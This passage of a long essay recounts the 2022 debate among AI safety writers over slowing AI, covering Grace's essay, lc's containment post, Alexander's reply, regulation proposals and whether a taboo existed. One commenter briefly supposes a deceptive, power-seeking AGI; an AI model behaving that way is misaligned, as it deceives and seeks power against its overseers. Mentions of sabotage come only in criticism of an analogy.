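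The sceptic's argument was stronger about privacy groups than about Bender and colleagues, whose main subject was the size of models. Even so, a company could have met many of their demands by buying clean energy, documenting its data and filtering out abusive text, and then built a larger model. An alliance would have had to insist on smaller models as well.

Rules addressing the ethics critics' complaints might still have slowed AI by accident. Grace thought regulators could delay AGI without understanding it, because badly aimed rules slow industries all the time. An EA Forum user later suggested that making companies respect artists' rights could slow all of them at once, and would be easier to achieve than a pause. If that is right, a general slowdown does not need as close a fit between complaint and remedy as the sceptic asked for, although a rule meant to stop one especially dangerous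 training run would still need a close fit.

Another forum user used the example of an imaginary council to explain the appeal of a coalition. If 30 per cent of its members care about present harms and 30 per cent about extinction, neither group can pass anything alone, but together they have a majority. The user thought the best time to form such an alliance had been several years earlier, before the distrust set in.

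### The fear of borrowed arguments

Some people who wanted slower AI were wary of others who wanted it for different reasons. One person who reviewed Grace's essay on LessWrong had been very hesitant about its strategy when reading an early draft. By the time of the review, slowing AI had become a much more common goal. The reviewer still ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022, but disliked many of the arguments that had since caught on, such as that AI would take jobs, violate copyright, spread disinformation or disrupt romantic relationships. The reviewer thought anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI would have to oppose a huge share of all technological progress, which has done humanity enormous good.

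The reviewer was personally tempted to side with people who held these concerns and cared little about extinction, and could easily see how doing so might gain ground. The reviewer thought an alliance was "probably even a good call", but that it was hard to be in one without coming to share an ally's beliefs.

The criticism applies to some of the arguments Bender and colleagues made, since air travel also uses a lot of energy and mostly benefits richer people. Their rule about documentation is harder to dismiss this way because it concerns a specific failure of developers to know what is in their own systems. Many safety researchers said much the same about the inside of neural networks, so they could have supported the rule without adopting any of the critics' beliefs.

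This was a respectable reason for caution in a community that put so much value on reasoning well. But an incompletely theorized agreement would have let each group support the same rule for its own stated reasons. The objection supports being honest about one's motives more than staying out of coalitions.

### How ethics scholars explain the split

The quarrel became more public in 2023, when Gebru, Bender and many other ethics researchers attacked the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) thought the two sides were confusing the evaluation of particular risks with the politics of risk. Someone can think extinction is possible and still object to how companies benefit from talking about it. Sætra and Danaher warned that if the two sides could not discuss risks properly, society might manage neither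 the short-term nor the long-term ones.

In *Measuring the Machine*, a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, Johnson (2026) looks for a deeper cause. In the first chapter, which began as a 2024 handbook essay, Johnson examines what responsible AI researchers are really arguing about and discusses their disputes in terms of functionalism and constructivism. Roughly, a functionalist evaluates a model by itself, as a predictor whose performance can be scored, while a constructivist looks at the people and institutions that give it meaning.

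Johnson is writing about responsible AI in general, but the distinction also fits the dispute over language models. Safety researchers asked what a larger model would be able to do, while Bender and colleagues asked whose words it had learned from and who would be harmed. If the disagreement is this deep, the clearer communication that Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended would have helped the two groups understand each other, but they would still have wanted different research.

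The AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, argued in a 2025 report that investment in AI serves to concentrate power among a few people, and that expertise about AI circulates mostly among urban elites. It criticized discussions of AI risk as often disconnected from people's material lives. It wanted to make AI matter to movements for economic populism and against "tech oligarchy". Some of these potential allies would also have fit into Alexander's coalition, but AI Now sought them to challenge the industry's power, a goal that did not require a theory of superintelligence.

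## What did the essays of 2022 argue, and how were they answered?

Most of the public argument about slowing AI took place in the last nine months of 2022. It began on April Fool's Day, when Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". His post did not recommend slowing AI. Although the title was a joke, the pessimism was real, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had already written in its December 2020 strategy update that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed".

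In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarized Yudkowsky's post as three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The second is that people should still try to raise the log odds of survival. The third is that they should do so by thinking of the work as dying with dignity.

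Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, because each roughly doubles the odds. So someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless still has a good reason to work on small improvements. Ladish was willing to assume the first two claims, but found the talk of dying demotivating. He preferred to "play to your outs", a card player's phrase for planning around the few draws that could still win.

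Yudkowsky did not recommend a delay, though it might seem an obvious way to improve the odds. In a line that Grace quotes, he denied that the problem was mainly a social or political one of getting people to listen. Most people who worked full-time on alignment were much less pessimistic than he was. But the forecast dates for AGI were also getting closer, and by July the date on the website Metaculus was about 13 years away. Some of Yudkowsky's readers concluded that if alignment was going badly and time was short, somebody should try to get more time.

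### Missile defence and delay

Later in April, lc published *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, which compared AGI to an Iranian nuclear bomb. Israel is a small country and does not rely on its missile defences alone. It also tries to delay the bomb by getting its allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging Iranian facilities and encouraging nuclear scientists to defect. lc likened alignment research to the missile defences and argued that the AI safety community was doing almost nothing to delay AGI.

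According to lc, an Israeli strategist would not be impressed by the argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually. Iran might never get one, or might get one only after everyone now living in Israel has died. Even if the bomb is coming, each day without it adds to the life expectancy of every Israeli. This last point is the most useful for AI, because it holds even if nobody ever solves alignment. A year's delay would give about eight billion people another year of life. People who despair of alignment should therefore be more interested in delay than people who are hopeful about it, and their lack of interest surprised lc.

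The post proposed only non-violent persuasion, such as lc's argument with members of EleutherAI, whose online chat was full of LessWrong jokes. They first sent lc their standard written defence, which was that somebody else would probably release similar models anyway. Later, some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing "cool stuff", however dangerous. The group soon began using its models for alignment research, but it had already hinted at this in the written defence, so lc's argument may have had little to do with the change. lc also wasn't sure that the group's work had ever sped up AGI.

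lc wanted an organisation that would do this properly. It could test approaches against each other, talk to the same people more than once and help them find other careers.

Several commenters attacked the comparison with Iran. One said that Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI has a practically unlimited supply of researchers and laboratories, so anyone who quits can be replaced. lc answered that only a few teams were moving the field towards AGI, and that they relied on ideas as much as on chips. But lc conceded that such delaying tactics would probably stop working if it became common knowledge that AGI would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

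This concession severely limits the strategy. Other companies had already learned from GPT-3's success that scaling works. Persuading a few gifted researchers to keep their ideas to themselves does little once the main idea is to spend more money. The same change helps regulators, though, because a project that costs billions is hard to hide.

Another commenter pointed out that Israel has the resources of a state, while lc was proposing an amateur effort. The comparison also had unfortunate associations, because Israel's campaign has included sabotage and, according to widespread allegations, the killing of scientists. One reader begged others not to harm AI researchers. Grace later guessed that the phrase "slowing down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, and that they understandably dropped the subject as soon as they could.

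### A case for clumsy regulation

In July a LessWrong user writing under the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug published *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*. The author complained that the community was betting everything on a few alignment researchers getting hired at the top laboratories and solving the problem before the "mad scientists in the office next door" switched on a doomsday machine. The author proposed slowing AI down with "stupid regulations" instead, since burdensome rules had slowed or even reversed progress in many other fields.

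The post pointed readers to the Twitter account of Kerry Vaughan, the critic Yudkowsky answered that August, and a separate post introducing it to the EA Forum reprinted one of his threads. Vaughan thought researchers would eventually work out how to align AI if they had enough time, so the real problem was that they had too little. He argued that the labs shortened that time every day, even if their leaders would never release a dangerous system, because each paper they published and each engineer they trained made it easier for somebody else to build one. This is a good reply to anyone who was content with the labs' promises to pause near the end, because it identifies a harm the labs do long before then.

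Readers on the EA Forum raised the familiar objection that careful countries and companies would fall behind. One added that a slowdown might undo itself, because American politicians might "hit the gas" if China caught up just as AI began to look important for the economy and for war. Another reader argued that if a laboratory falls behind as soon as it slows down for safety, it isn't clear what the safety-minded people inside it can achieve without regulation. The first reader replied that a laboratory with a lead can slow down somewhat without falling behind. That is true, but the value of having those people inside then depends on the size of the lead.

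A third reader divided the future into three cases. If AGI would be harmless, slowing down is bad. If it would be dangerous and more research can fix it, slowing down is very good. If it would be dangerous and research can't fix it, slowing down makes no difference. Somebody quickly corrected the last case, arguing on much the same grounds as lc that if nothing can make AGI safe, delaying it is very good.

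A year after the July post, its author reconsidered it, admitting to having been emotional and not very careful. The author now thought that some of the 2022 objections had been good and many had been "pretty dumb". The new post proposed requiring that people can understand the inner workings of new systems to a reasonable degree, and that the systems pass a set of safety tests. If enough people came to accept the danger, governments should also cap the computing power used in any one training run, and lower the cap over time to cancel out improvements in algorithms. This proposal is much better, because a falling cap at least tries to deal with the worry that researchers would respond to limits on chips by inventing cleverer methods.

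By then another forum user thought the original plan was unnecessary because regulation would come by default. This user expected AI to get visibly more powerful over several years, and argued that most people do not want machines to upend their lives and that governments can easily control the supply of chips. If so, the quality of the rules is what matters, and campaigning for stupid ones might lock them in.

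### The plan that nobody could describe

*Why Not Slow AI Progress?* by Scott Alexander, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) dates to 8 August, cited both lc's post and the July post. To show how strange the AI community looked, Alexander joked about a fossil fuel community in which Greta Thunberg might get bored with protesting and become a coal baron. He allowed that this mixing of campaigners and companies could make sense for AI, since building AI and aligning it might go together, as building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing do. An engineer can make an aeroplane safe, but nobody can make coal harmless by working at a coal company. The coal comparison is therefore fair only to people who doubt that the laboratories will learn to align what they build.

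Alexander also gave some evidence for the other side, writing that the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he called the fastest way to lose all support.

At the end of his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described asking people in AI policy what the plan was. Some believed that others were taking care of it, and some wondered whether it was being kept secret. He respected them and could see reasons for discretion, but he did not get the impression that the field had many breakthroughs to show. He titled the section "The Plan Is To Come Up With A Plan". This weakens the case for patience he had just made. He had defended good relations with the companies partly because they might lead to sensible regulation or a well-timed pause, but nobody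 he asked could tell him how.

Many readers took Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an argument against slowing AI, understandably, since he found little to say for turning against the companies. In September, in a passage reprinted in an archive entry on the essay, he described it as an overview of different opinions. In March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI, writing, "I'm not against it." He said that every few weeks somebody had written an essay asking why nobody was trying to slow AI, everyone had agreed with it, and nothing had happened. He had wanted to move the discussion on to specifics, but people now wrote the same essay and blamed him.

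His essay is still the best summary of why people held back, but it shouldn't count as the testimony of a committed opponent.

### What Grace concluded

By mid-September, Katja Grace had recorded an interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi in which she was working out her answer to Alexander, including her doubts that AI was an arms race at all. She put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7 per cent. lc had addressed people who thought alignment was nearly hopeless, whereas Grace thought humanity would probably survive but still wanted people to consider slowing down.

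Other writers were also writing about the subject that autumn. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, had written *Paths Untaken*, an essay on technological restraint. Grace says the essay and a spreadsheet of his inspired her examples. In November several forum posts discussed ways of "buying time". Grace's essay appeared on 22 December, three weeks after ChatGPT, but she had been making the argument for months.

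She wrote that she could go either way on whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, but tentatively guessed that they should. She mainly argued that people should think about it, because she had heard no reason good enough to dismiss the idea at once. Critics who responded as though she had proposed a moratorium overstated her claim.

### Technologies that people held back

Some people told Grace that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She replied with a list of technologies that seemed valuable to her but that people, worried about safety or ethics, had developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have. The list included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs, human cloning and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

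Her most striking case is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and some much worse diseases. The American drug regulator banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A single agency held back obviously useful research for a generation. But the ban can't explain the whole delay, since there was still no licensed vaccine when Grace wrote, years after it ended. The case also shows the harm excessive caution can do, which supporters of a slowdown tend to mention less.

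A technology can progress surprisingly slowly even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace took penicillin as evidence that the economic forces behind technology are less powerful than people think. It is weaker evidence about AI, because few people in 1930 realised how valuable the mould was, while in 2022 some of the world's richest companies were already competing to build larger models.

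Several commenters on LessWrong offered gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as a counterexample. Its risks are easy to understand, it has no powerful industry behind it, and the world had just been through a pandemic. Yet the American government had paused its funding for some of this work and then resumed it. One commenter asked why governments would stop AI if they would not stop this research. Another answered that the United States had just denied China its best AI chips, at great cost and disruption, and had never done anything comparable about dangerous viruses. So governments evidently put AI in a different category. But the chip controls were aimed at a rival, and a government may be much more willing to slow a rival's technology than its own.

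The commenters also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Grace had called non-proliferation an impressive piece of coordination. One reader objected that five countries had the bomb before the treaty, about four more got it afterwards, and the big powers went on to build thousands of warheads. That counted as success only because a few countries can own bombs without anything terrible happening. If the first bomb had been likely to set fire to the atmosphere, the same record would have been a disaster. For people who expect a single misaligned AI to kill everyone, AI is like that first bomb, so the history of nuclear weapons shows that countries can slow the spread of a technology but gives much less hope that they can stop it everywhere.

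One commenter distinguished new technologies from those the economy already depends on. Governments could restrict genetically modified crops fairly cheaply because hardly anyone was using them yet, whereas replacing fossil fuels is slow and expensive because everyone uses them. If this is right, slowing AI gets harder as more businesses come to rely on it, which is a reason to act early rather than follow the common advice to save restraint until the systems are more advanced.

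Grace was right that people often hold back valuable technologies, so there are precedents for slowing AI. But her examples don't show that people can hold back a technology as profitable as AI, for long enough, in every country that matters.

### Eleven ways to do it

Grace listed eleven actions more ordinary than sabotage or a world government:

1. Don't devote a career or a fortune to advancing AI.
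2. Persuade researchers, funders, chip makers and institutions to stop advancing it too.
3. Get them to stop even if they disagree, through negotiation, payment or public criticism.
4. Tell the world about the danger, for instance with convincing demonstrations, opinion pieces, television appearances and science fiction.
5. Organise the researchers who think their own work could kill everybody, so that they can refuse to do it together.
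6. Move money and people from building large, poorly understood systems to understanding them.
7. Write down the precautions that laboratories should take in particular future situations, including when to stop.
8. Reduce the supply of computing power, through regulation, trade policy or simply buying up chips.
9. Adopt policies inside a laboratory that slow other laboratories, such as publishing less.
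10. Change scientific publishing so that dangerous results spread less.
11. Talk to the people who could do any of these things, or help them.

Grace's tenth idea has a precedent. Around 1940, Leo Szilárd and other physicists wanted to keep nuclear research from helping Germany, but scientists need credit for their discoveries. Some therefore sent papers to journals to establish that they had been first, and asked the editors to hold back publication. Grace imagined a journal that would check a result, announce only that it existed, record who found it, and pay researchers for taking part.

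Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, replied in the comments on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), an EA Forum post that linked to Grace's essay. He agreed with many of her points but thought she had grouped together very different things, many of which were already happening and some of which were not really about slowing AI. He would define slowing AI as reducing the rate at which the best or average AI systems in the world improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He agreed that there was relatively little work on that, but thought many of her arguments corrected misconceptions about AI policy in general.

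Another forum user asked how companies could restrain deployment without slowing progress, since releasing less would leave them with less revenue to invest. Brundage answered that the link between revenue from releases and progress had historically been weak. Chips had become cheaper because of video games and other uses unrelated to the most powerful models, and Google supported DeepMind as a long-term investment. He thought companies could be much more careful without stopping releases, because they mostly lacked good ideas about safety and people to carry them out. He added that the link might get stronger as more companies released powerful language models, and ChatGPT soon made it much stronger.

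Brundage is right that a list running from writing science fiction to restricting the chip trade is too broad to support or oppose as a whole. But the breadth also helps Grace, because someone who rejects the idea of slowing AI has to object to all eleven actions. Objections about China or angering researchers apply strongly to some actions and hardly at all to others. Writing down in advance when a laboratory should stop, for example, gives a rival no advantage until the laboratory has to stop.

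### Coordination without a treaty

People who told Grace that the world could never coordinate on slowing AI usually had in mind a treaty that every country would sign and then be tempted to break. She pointed out that large numbers of people behave alike without a treaty. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who prefer them to modern clothes, because it would now be weird. Norms about acceptable speech can last even if few people agree with the reasons for them, since anyone who fails to condemn an offender may be condemned too.

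Something similar could happen with AI. If many people came to disapprove of AI research, even some researchers who weren't worried themselves would leave the field or never join it. Different countries might also pass similar laws without negotiating.

A commenter on LessWrong recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would help if doing dangerous research were really "cringe", and Yudkowsky replying that human psychology doesn't work that way. The commenter had come to disagree, arguing that the stigma on genetically engineering people isn't fixed by human nature, because our culture finds it embarrassing but one can easily imagine a culture that would find it exciting.

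The commenter was probably right that stigma can attach to a field of research. But such norms can survive even when some people break them. One person wearing a bustle in the street hurts nobody, whereas one laboratory that ignores a norm against dangerous AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Social disapproval could therefore slow AI by making it harder to hire people and raise money, which is all Grace needed for a slowdown, but it could not be relied on to enforce a complete halt.

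### What a few years might buy

Grace thought that huge efforts to slow AGI could be worth it even if they delayed it by only a couple of years. A year's delay adds eight billion person-years, she argued, and even a tiny share of them spent on the problem would be a lot of work. Relations between countries change fairly often, so a government that refuses to cooperate today might agree in two years. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 when people realised that a pandemic was coming. A campaign that gains one year might therefore gain several more. She also doubted that delays would be limited to a year or two, since technologies that regulators or the public dislike are often delayed much longer.

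A sceptic in the comments asked why anyone expected progress on alignment without dangerous systems to experiment on. Another commenter replied that researchers wouldn't learn how to build an honest AGI just by having a deceptive, power-seeking one to test. Some theoretical work also can't be hurried, because researchers need time to discard a bad theory and think of a better one. The years before dangerous systems exist therefore have some value, though nobody knows how much.

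Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a later attack on the whole approach, criticized the assumption that slower development will necessarily be more careful. This is a serious objection to any accidental slowdown. Rules that only add paperwork might produce the same reckless system two years later. But Grace's argument requires only that some of the extra time be useful, and alignment researchers outside the companies would keep working whatever the companies did. Her argument is strongest for people who think alignment research is making progress, and for those who agree with lc that a few more years of life are worth having in any case.

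### The double standard

Grace said her strongest view was that people in AI safety were not ambitious enough about slowing AI. They put enormous effort into the enormous difficulties of alignment research, she argued, but when someone suggested slowing AI, they looked for a reason to give up. She compared them to someone who is invited to the beach and says a package is coming, then that it might be windy, and finds a new problem each time one is solved. A more willing friend would go even without a towel or a car. If Yudkowsky had taken the first friend's attitude to alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have given up at the first obstacle, and there would be no AI safety community.

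One commenter thought the comparison relied on a trick with the word "we". In the commenter's view, giant companies, not LessWrong's users, were building a godlike AI, while a few "nerds off to the side" studied how to steer it. This is a reasonable description of 2022, but it doesn't fit the earlier years, when the Singularity Institute hoped to design a safe superintelligence itself.

A better reply is that people have different skills. Someone who is good at mathematics and has never spoken to a politician may do more for safety by proving theorems. Rohin Shah gave a version of this as his third reason for doubting a slowdown, after his worries about overhang and penalising careful companies. In remarks that a reader quoted under the EA Forum copy of Grace's essay, he said his resources were limited and he thought it better to use them to develop good alignment techniques than to try to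 prevent AGI. He stressed that this reason was specific to him.

Shah's reason is a good one for Shah, but it can't justify a whole community's choice, because a community can recruit people with political skills, as this one had recruited mathematicians. Another commenter suspected that AI safety people were inexperienced in politics, uncomfortable with it, and inclined to think badly of governments. The essay's complaint about the double standard holds up best. It applies even if slowing AI is hard, because people should still find out how hard it is before they give up, and in 2022 Alexander had asked around and found nobody who could describe a plan.

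### Can ignorant regulators do any good?

Grace wasn't worried that regulators would misunderstand AI, since it takes much less knowledge to obstruct something than to make it work. But she wanted people to choose good technologies over bad ones. She hoped that narrow AI, built for purposes such as medicine, might still lengthen people's lives, so her generation could avoid AGI without giving up its hopes. A commenter saw a tension between these positions. An ignorant regulator may well slow both the medical system and the dangerous one, or only the medical system, because its makers sell to hospitals and must obey more rules.

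The commenter had a point, because clumsy regulation is good enough for someone who wants less AI of every kind, but Grace wanted to keep some AI. The July author's move from stupid regulations to safety tests and limits on training runs suggests that others came to see the problem too.

Grace also argued that a person who hasn't thought hard about a question should favour actions that are good on most views of the world. Slowing a dangerous technology seemed to her such an action, whereas winning an arms race is good only if a complicated theory is correct. A reader replied that many people close to the American government would see staying ahead of China in every technology as plainly good, and human extinction by AI as the complicated theory. Grace's rule does not settle the question, because people disagree about which action it favours.

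### Evidence first

The most substantial criticism came from a LessWrong commenter who thought Grace had overestimated how many people agreed with her. In the commenter's view, the median machine learning researcher did see some risk of extinction, but researchers and policymakers mostly considered it too speculative to outweigh the benefits of AI. If they believed the danger was high, governments would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on understanding AI systems, as they did on subsidising chip factories, and top researchers would be applying in large numbers to work on safety.

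Companies were no more convinced, and most would not spend even a small part of their profits on reducing the risk, so there was little point in asking them to give up all of them. The commenter thought it would be much easier to get companies to fund research that could demonstrate a problem, or to let outsiders test their models. Better evidence would help every kind of response, including a slowdown. Advocates who pretended to have more support than they did would choose the wrong strategies.

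Grace's evidence that people are easy to convince was encouraging but thin. A make-up artist had ranted to her about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had excitedly agreed with her and shown her a book on the subject. One reader credited her with changing their mind about Alexander's arguments, but said friends and family thought they were crazy whenever they brought the subject up. Someone else cited a YouGov survey suggesting that Americans were somewhat worried about AI, but much less than about climate change or nuclear war. Several people asked for proper polling, including questions that also gave respondents the arguments against a slowdown.

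The critic was probably right about the state of opinion in December 2022. Officials were not going to limit AI research over a risk their own advisers did not take seriously. But another commenter thought attitudes were changing too fast for past behaviour to be a good guide, and noted that public opposition to genetically modified crops had slowed them even though it was weaker than public feeling about climate change. Asking for restraint also does not seem to require gathering evidence first. Grace's own list of ways to slow AI included convincing demonstrations of danger, and a laboratory can agree to outside tests and, at the same time, agree to stop if it fails them.

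## Was the silence a taboo or a considered judgment?

The essays of 2022 brought out many reasons for not slowing AI, but those reasons may not be why people had kept quiet. Some members of the AI safety community thought an unwritten norm, backed by discomfort or penalties, had stopped people from examining the idea. Others said they had examined it and decided against it. People may instead have favoured slower AI but thought that saying so would backfire, or they may have had motives they would not have liked to defend.

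| Explanation | What people would have done in private | What would have happened when somebody raised the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Avoided the thought without being able to say much about why | Discomfort, coldness or penalties |
| Considered judgment | Debated it and worked out reasons | Counterarguments, and changes of mind when the evidence changed |
| Strategic silence | Favoured slower AI | Requests to keep quiet or wait |
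| Motives people would not defend | Wanted AI soon, or worried about their image or career | A new objection whenever somebody answered an old one |

These explanations can overlap. A few senior people might think hard about a slowdown, decide that asking for one would do harm, and tell newcomers not to bother. If the newcomers repeat the advice without knowing the reasons behind it, a considered judgment has become something close to a taboo.

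lc, whose LessWrong post of April 2022 started the argument about the word, suspected something like this. The post called the lack of earlier posts on the subject a bit of a "Chesterton's fence", after G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. lc guessed that people mostly thought such strategies infeasible or too risky. So even the person who introduced the word "taboo" thought that judgment explained much of the silence.

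### The argument under lc's post

lc had first written of being surprised to learn, informally, that this sort of thinking was taboo. One commenter flatly denied it. He had been discussing the idea with various people, off and on, for five years, and they took it seriously. He pointed out that people can reject an idea, or take it less seriously than they should, without its being taboo. He was evidently the same commenter who had compared AI to fossil fuels in a world without climatologists, and he now thought the idea was a good one.

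He still wanted a well-coordinated group to carry it out after a lot of planning, and lone individuals to stay out of it. His reason was the "unilateralist's curse". If twenty people each decide separately whether to do something that might be harmful, the most optimistic of them may go ahead even though the other nineteen think it a mistake. The usual remedy is for everyone to hold back until the group has talked. This is a reasoned policy, but a newcomer who isn't part of the conversations may find it hard to distinguish from a taboo.

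Someone else commented that the subject did seem taboo. Trying to think about it made the commenter feel inhibited in a way that was hard to describe. The feeling was like asking a stranger a silly question with no excuse, or like being asked by a shop clerk, very early in the pandemic, why they were buying so many canned goods. The commenter thought this was a "social flinch" that people should examine.

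A third participant made the strongest claim, that people strongly enforced an unwritten rule and hardly ever acknowledged it. The participant said that effective altruists put a high value on tolerating the people who run things and were afraid of making powerful enemies, and cited Steven Byrnes's comment, the most prominent one under the post, as an example of this enforcement. But Byrnes had given reasons that lc and others could answer, and several did. If every reasoned objection counts as enforcement, open debate can never be evidence against a taboo.

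A fourth person had always found the idea obvious and was repeatedly surprised that people didn't discuss it more. This person felt free to brainstorm about it but perhaps somewhat inhibited about acting on it, because a bad attempt could make it harder for everyone else to coordinate. The difference between discussing the idea and acting on it explains some of the disagreement, since those who denied the taboo were mostly talking about discussion among colleagues, whereas lc had proposed an organisation that would contact AI researchers and ask them to stop.

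lc gave way, admitting that the subject wasn't actually taboo and that the word had been a mistake, but still reported "a lot of weird resistance" to bringing it up. The post now says "quasi-taboo". Another reader had thought "taboo" a bit strong too, but had known at once what lc meant.

Eight months later, Grace endorsed the weaker term, "quasi-taboo". She suspected that it arose partly because people feared seeming uncooperative and partly because they associated slower AI with antisocial methods. She based this on what she had noticed in conversations in her own part of the community.

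### Did anyone pay a price?

If a rule is strongly enforced, some people should have been punished for breaking it, and the thread under lc's post contains one example. The commenter who believed in the unwritten rule said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had quietly blacklisted people from a documentary about Covid because they were too disrespectful about how governments had handled the pandemic.

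Later accounts describe a smaller incident. The money came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and one of its managers said that people shouldn't treat a fund manager's remarks as the Centre's views. Two advisers had said that featuring one possible interviewee might be unwise. One of the film-makers recalled an off-the-record request to consider leaving out a blogger, mainly because the blogger had criticised American public health agencies so harshly. Nobody had asked the film-makers to exclude the other two people in the story.

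Grantmakers did, at least once, discreetly discourage film-makers from including a critic. This fits the claim that effective altruists cared about staying on good terms with institutions. It isn't evidence of a penalty for advocating slower AI, since the blogger's offence concerned a different subject, and the grantmakers only asked the film-makers to consider leaving him out.

Another commenter on Grace's essay claimed that some people faced much harsher penalties. Depending on where they worked, advocating the suppression of AI research was supposedly close to advocating treason, and they could lose a promotion or a job just for associating with advocates. The commenter hinted at knowing more but gave no cases. A sceptical reader asked what would happen to someone who organised a protest outside DeepMind. If the claim is true, it probably applies to people in or near national security,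 who were a small part of the community and would have said little on a public forum anyway.

lc's own reception was friendly. The post collected nearly 650 points from LessWrong's voters, an unusually high score. Several readers offered to help start the proposed organisation, one of them with experience in public relations, and somebody set up a spreadsheet of interested people. Another offered to recommend the idea to the Future Fund, then one of effective altruism's richest new funders, whose competition for project ideas had already closed.

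The agreement made one reader doubt whether the consensus against slowing AI had ever been real. He wondered if it was a "signaling equilibrium", in which people profess a view because they think everybody else expects it. Such a consensus could collapse as soon as somebody spoke up, which would explain the agreement. The upvotes are weak evidence for this, because an upvote often means only that a post is worth reading, and people who had considered the idea and found it hopeless had less reason to vote. lc was also pseudonymous, which made the post safer to write, so its friendly reception is little evidence of what would have happened to a known researcher with a grant to renew.

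### Critch and the people outside

Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI until about 2017, made a related complaint in a comment on Grace's essay. Since leaving, he had kept telling people in the community that the public could easily understand the danger. He had explained to Uber drivers, academics and people at parties that things smarter than people can outsmart them and cause trouble. Yet on LessWrong it had felt to him "fraught to even suggest" that people outside the site might recognise the risk and so be worth coordinating with.

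Critch used one of his own earlier posts as an example. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had replied to it with the question about gain-of-function research, which governments had not banned either. LessWrong users gave the reply 139 points, and Critch thought something odd was going on.

Other commenters objected strongly. One called the accusation hyperbolic and unfair, saying that the field of AI governance was founded on the idea that outsiders could recognise the risk and were worth working with. Another said that people suggested coordination all the time, but that some plans were more promising than others. This commenter recalled that even Yudkowsky had apparently long thought a DeepMind monopoly on AGI was worth protecting, which would have required cooperation with people far from LessWrong. A safety researcher in Berkeley reported that colleagues there respected governance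 work. Several people defended Wentworth's question as a good one, and one of them had read the whole earlier thread without finding an answer.

The objectors were right about the literal claim, since researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere were openly studying how governments and companies might cooperate on AI, and Open Philanthropy paid for some of the work. The popularity of Wentworth's reply is better evidence of disagreement than of a taboo, because he had asked a question that a supporter of Critch's position should be able to answer.

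But AI governance could flourish without anyone asking governments to slow AI now, because researchers could instead study treaties, publication rules or ways to pause near the end of AI development. Grace thought people were "wincing" from the plain idea of slowing AI and considering only versions with other labels, though she allowed that this might be unfair. Critch and his critics were arguing about whether people could talk about involving outsiders. People could, but they might still not have been able to talk about a slowdown.

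Critch's experience also illustrates how a good argument can discourage people. Someone who proposes the same thing several times and meets a clever, popular objection each time may start to feel that the subject is unwelcome, even though the people objecting may feel that they are only debating it.

### How much had people worked out?

If the silence was a considered judgment, people should have debated slowdown in private, and there is good evidence that they did. Grace thanked 28 people by name, and quite a few others, for discussing or encouraging her essay. They included Critch, Nick Beckstead, Luke Muehlhauser and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Most of these conversations probably took place in 2022, so they can't show what people were discussing in 2017. The commenter's memory of five years of discussion is better evidence for the earlier period.

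Some people had also worked out objections that were more specific than "it can't be done". One commenter under lc's post supported efforts to persuade AI researchers but worried that advocates would become "ideological repeaters", people who deliver a message without thinking about the reply. Researchers surrounded by such people would reasonably conclude that others were engaged in a power struggle and stop listening to their arguments. The same commenter thought warnings could give away useful information. An argument that AGI will be dangerous is also an argument that very general, very powerful methods exist, and an ambitious researcher might go looking for them. (lc thought this worry was overblown, at least for researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, who were already looking.)

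A commenter on Grace's essay argued that if doubling the speed of safety research takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress, a community with limited resources should always choose to speed up safety research, which also makes no enemies. The argument works if all that matters is how much safety research gets done before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose safety needs ten years of work at the present rate and AGI is five years away. Either doubling the rate of safety research or halving the rate of AI progress would allow the work to be finished in time. But doubling a budget seldom doubles the speed of research, especially when the research depends on a few people having new ideas, and nobody in the discussion had estimated the resources either option would take.

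Others didn't share lc's premises. One reader expected the future to fall somewhere between wonderful and terrible, and thought that making the world better now would probably help with alignment too. The reader offered this disagreement as part of the answer to lc's question about why so few people thought in terms of containment. People who consider disaster unlikely have less reason to want a delay, so their silence can be explained without a taboo.

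A careful analysis of slowing AI, written before 2022, is hard to find. Beckstead used a short model to examine whether faster AI would make the world safer, and Stuart Russell gave reasons for not expecting a ban. Neither compared the modest measures that Grace later listed. The AI safety community had produced a mathematical model of a race between AI developers in 2013, and its members were used to writing at great length about unlikely possibilities. If they had carefully rejected one of the most obvious responses to AI risk, somebody would probably have published the reasoning.

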